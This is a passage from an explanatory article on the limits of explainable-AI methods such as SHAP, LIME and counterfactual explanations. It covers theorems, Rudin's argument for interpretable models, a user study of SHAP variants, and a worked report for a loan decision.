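The theorem about trees also assumes continuous data. If every column has only a few possible values, the leaves can't shrink indefinitely, and SHAP can reveal a great deal. Take the earlier product of two independent coin flips, which outputs 1 at (1, 1) and gives each feature a score of 0.375. Let a, b and c be the unknown outputs at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The two scores imply

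a − 3b − c = 0 and b − 3a − c = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a = b, and then c = −2a. If outputs can't be negative, all three must be 0, so the product is the only model that fits. A reader who knows how the features are distributed could recover the entire model from one explanation.

That reasoning fails when the two features always match. Günther and colleagues prove a continuous version of this for models that are constant on each cell of a grid. The scores are informative when the data cover the whole square, but not when all the data lie on its diagonal and the outputs average zero. Marginal SHAP also depends on the model's outputs off the diagonal, which can change without affecting any real prediction. Because of unrealistic inputs, a score can therefore be uninformative about real cases even when the software computes it perfectly.

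### What the theorems leave open

Under both theorems, you can't infer how a model behaves at other inputs from the scores alone, but you can still use the scores to decide what to examine next. When LIME gave weight to the word "Posting" in a message about religion, its developers had a reason to suspect a fault, and anyone could confirm this by deleting the word from other messages. Günther and colleagues also consider explanations useful for debugging code and exploring data, where an occasional false lead does little harm.

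Once the user has a specific question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. Running models A and B at 4, 5 and 6 shows which one rises. A few runs don't show what happens between those inputs, but a limit on how fast the output can change narrows the possibilities. If the output can change by at most 0.2 per unit of input, and is 0.4 at 4 and 0.5 at 5, then at 4.5 it must be between 0.4 and 0.5.

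Some explanations come with a guarantee of this kind. A counterfactual explanation gives an input for which the model's decision would be different. If it is the nearest such input, every input closer to the case must get the same decision as the case. This is informative even when the models are decision trees of unlimited depth. Günther and colleagues point out that practical software searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. An arbitrary counterfactual establishes the model's decision at that input but not at the inputs around it.

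Conclusions about the world need evidence beyond a single model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining a model with a different random seed changed the feature with the highest SHAP value in 68% of 77 public datasets. The scores can be correct for each model even when the factor that matters most for, say, loan defaults differs between models. Someone who wants to know which factor matters most should at least compare several trained models. Someone contesting a decision needs an explanation only of the model that made it.

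### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that important decisions call for a model people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules. An explanation that matched a complicated model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong can't rely on it in any case.

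This argument applies more to surrogates such as LIME's than to occlusion or SHAP. An occlusion score can be exactly right and still leave out almost everything else about the model. Rudin illustrates this separate fault, incompleteness, with two heat maps of the same photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look nearly identical, so they show which parts of the image the classifier uses but not why it would choose either label.

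Close agreement with the model doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model fitted to a system's scores can use race to imitate them even if the system doesn't use race. She proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

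Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. Three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If each of those entries had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of the questionnaires would contain at least one mistake. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, restates her proposal that nobody should use a black box (a model too complicated or too secret to follow) for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

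Rudin's case is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, which supply most of her evidence. A lender, for example, can fit a small model first and then measure how much a complicated one improves on it, if at all. The theorem about trees also supports her case, since shallow trees are easier to read and are the ones for which SHAP is informative.

Language is harder, because nobody has a short list of rules for writing text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to apply the idea to language. Before choosing each word, its model, Steerling-8B, passes its internal results through a layer that draws on a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The contributions of the concepts and of an unnamed remainder add up exactly to the model's raw score for each word. Training also masks words at random, so inputs with missing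 words resemble those the model was trained on. This removes one of the main objections to hiding words.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments at smaller scales, the penalty for adding the concept layer did not grow with model size. But a reader can follow only the last step of the calculation, not how the network gets from the text to the concepts, so the design offers much less than Rudin's three rules do.

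### The case for imperfect methods

In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Christoph Molnar objects to what he calls "explainability perfectionism", the view that people shouldn't use explanation methods until researchers have settled exactly what the methods measure. He once got a shock by touching a toaster's heating element with a spoon, but still thinks toasters do more good than harm. Likewise, he argues, a scenario in which SHAP misleads someone doesn't prove that people should stop using it. He concedes that it is hard to show whether the benefits outweigh the harm, because that would require a representative sample of real uses and a way to measure success.

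Molnar gives two reasons for optimism. The first is that different methods usually give a coherent picture of a model in his experience, which he describes as anecdotal. The second is that SHAP gives sensible results for simple models. For example, if a model is additive, plotting a feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values across many records reproduces the model's curve for that feature, apart from a vertical shift.

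There is broader evidence against the claim about coherence. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey point out that much of that disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things. Before treating a difference as a real conflict, they suggest checking that both methods use the same output, features, baseline and removal rule, and that both have converged. Agreement needs checking too, because two methods that cover images with the same grey squares can share the same bias.

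The point about additive models is sound and compatible with Günther and colleagues' finding that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models built from unlimited trees. Each plotted point gives the exact height of the curve at one value. Joining the points assumes that the curve doesn't jump between them, which is reasonable for a smooth model and a thousand records. Molnar and the theorists disagree mainly about whether users may rely on such assumptions. A data scientist looking for errors usually can, but a court or a rejected applicant has good reason to ask for evidence that the assumption holds.

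### How eight versions of SHAP affected people's decisions

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, measured directly how much explanations helped users. They asked 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, to review cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, home loans, income and card fraud. In each of 3,735 reviews, the participant saw a model's risk score and decided whether the case was a risk. In most reviews, the participant also saw a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, computed with one of eight value functions chosen at random. In the rest, the participant saw no explanation. Participants didn't know which version they were seeing.

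The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each explanation with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

| How the version fills in missing values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Column averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values spread evenly over a range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
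| Marginal removal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal removal, each column drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional removal | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Records with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably made people more accurate, but column averages, conditional removal and counterfactual cases clearly made them more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, meaning too much trust in a machine's advice. The results are consistent with that, but they could also mean that people had been too unsure before. Distinguishing the two would require testing whether explanations make people follow the model more often when it is wrong.

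The accuracy figures are also imprecise. For conditional removal, the standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 1.44 for the odds ratio. For someone who is right 80% of the time without help, that means accuracy with help could be anywhere from 73% to 85%. The study found no benefit, but its results don't rule out a modest one.

The rise in confidence is more worrying because two of the versions that raised it most were among the least accurately computed. To produce all the explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate the Shapley values. The approximation named the same top feature as a slower reference calculation 80% of the time for ordinary marginal removal, but only 63% of the time for conditional removal and 53% for counterfactual cases.

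Participants found the explanations clearest when the method drew each missing value separately. This ignores every relationship between columns, so it tends to create the least realistic inputs. Good results on deletion tests didn't predict clarity or confidence either. People may find a chart clear even if it describes the model poorly, and an accurate chart may not help them make a decision.

### Reporting one loan decision

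Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items to publish with any set of scores. For example, a lender's model might give an applicant a 0.34 probability of default, when the lender approves only applications below 0.20. The model's average output is 0.12. The applicant's SHAP scores are +0.11 for her debt ratio, +0.06 for missed payments, +0.03 for income and +0.02 for everything else, which add up to the 0.22 difference between her result and the average. The lender's report could read as follows.

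| Item | What the lender reports |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted decision trees trained on the lender's past loans; probability of default |
| Features and display | 12 columns; signed scores, with the three largest shown separately |
| Reference data | 1,000 past applications drawn at random |
| Value function | Marginal removal |
| Sets of features used | All of them, through an exact algorithm for trees |
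| Guaranteed properties | Scores add up to 0.22; a column the model never uses gets zero |
| Approximation and chance | A second draw of 1,000 applications moved no score by more than 0.01 |
| Sanity check | Training on shuffled labels produced an unrelated ranking |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity when removing up to three columns; change in the scores after tiny changes to the application |
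| Known weaknesses | Income and debt ratio are correlated, so some altered inputs are unrealistic |

The checklist's own example, also a credit model, shows how easily a report can miss something. It states that the calculation has no sampling error because the algorithm is exact, but the scores still depend on which 1,000 reference records the lender sampled. The checklist also asks for measures of both faithfulness and stability, and the example gives only the first.

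Another analyst can reproduce the scores from a complete report, but none of the ten items states the conclusion that the scores are meant to support. The lender should add that conclusion and a direct test of it. For example, the applicant might ask whether paying off part of her debt would have changed the decision. Subtracting the debt ratio's score from her output can't answer this, because the score is an average contribution and not the effect of a particular repayment. The result, 0.23, is therefore not valid evidence that she would still have been rejected.

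To answer her, the lender changes the application and runs the model again. A repayment would lower both her total debt and her debt ratio, so the lender lowers both to keep the application consistent. Suppose the output is 0.31 at a debt ratio of 35% and 0.19 at 30%. The lender can then tell her that this model would have approved the same application with her debt reduced to 30% of her income. It can't conclude from these runs that 25% would also have been enough unless it knows that the model's output never rises as debt falls. It also can't promise the same result next year if it retrains the model before then.
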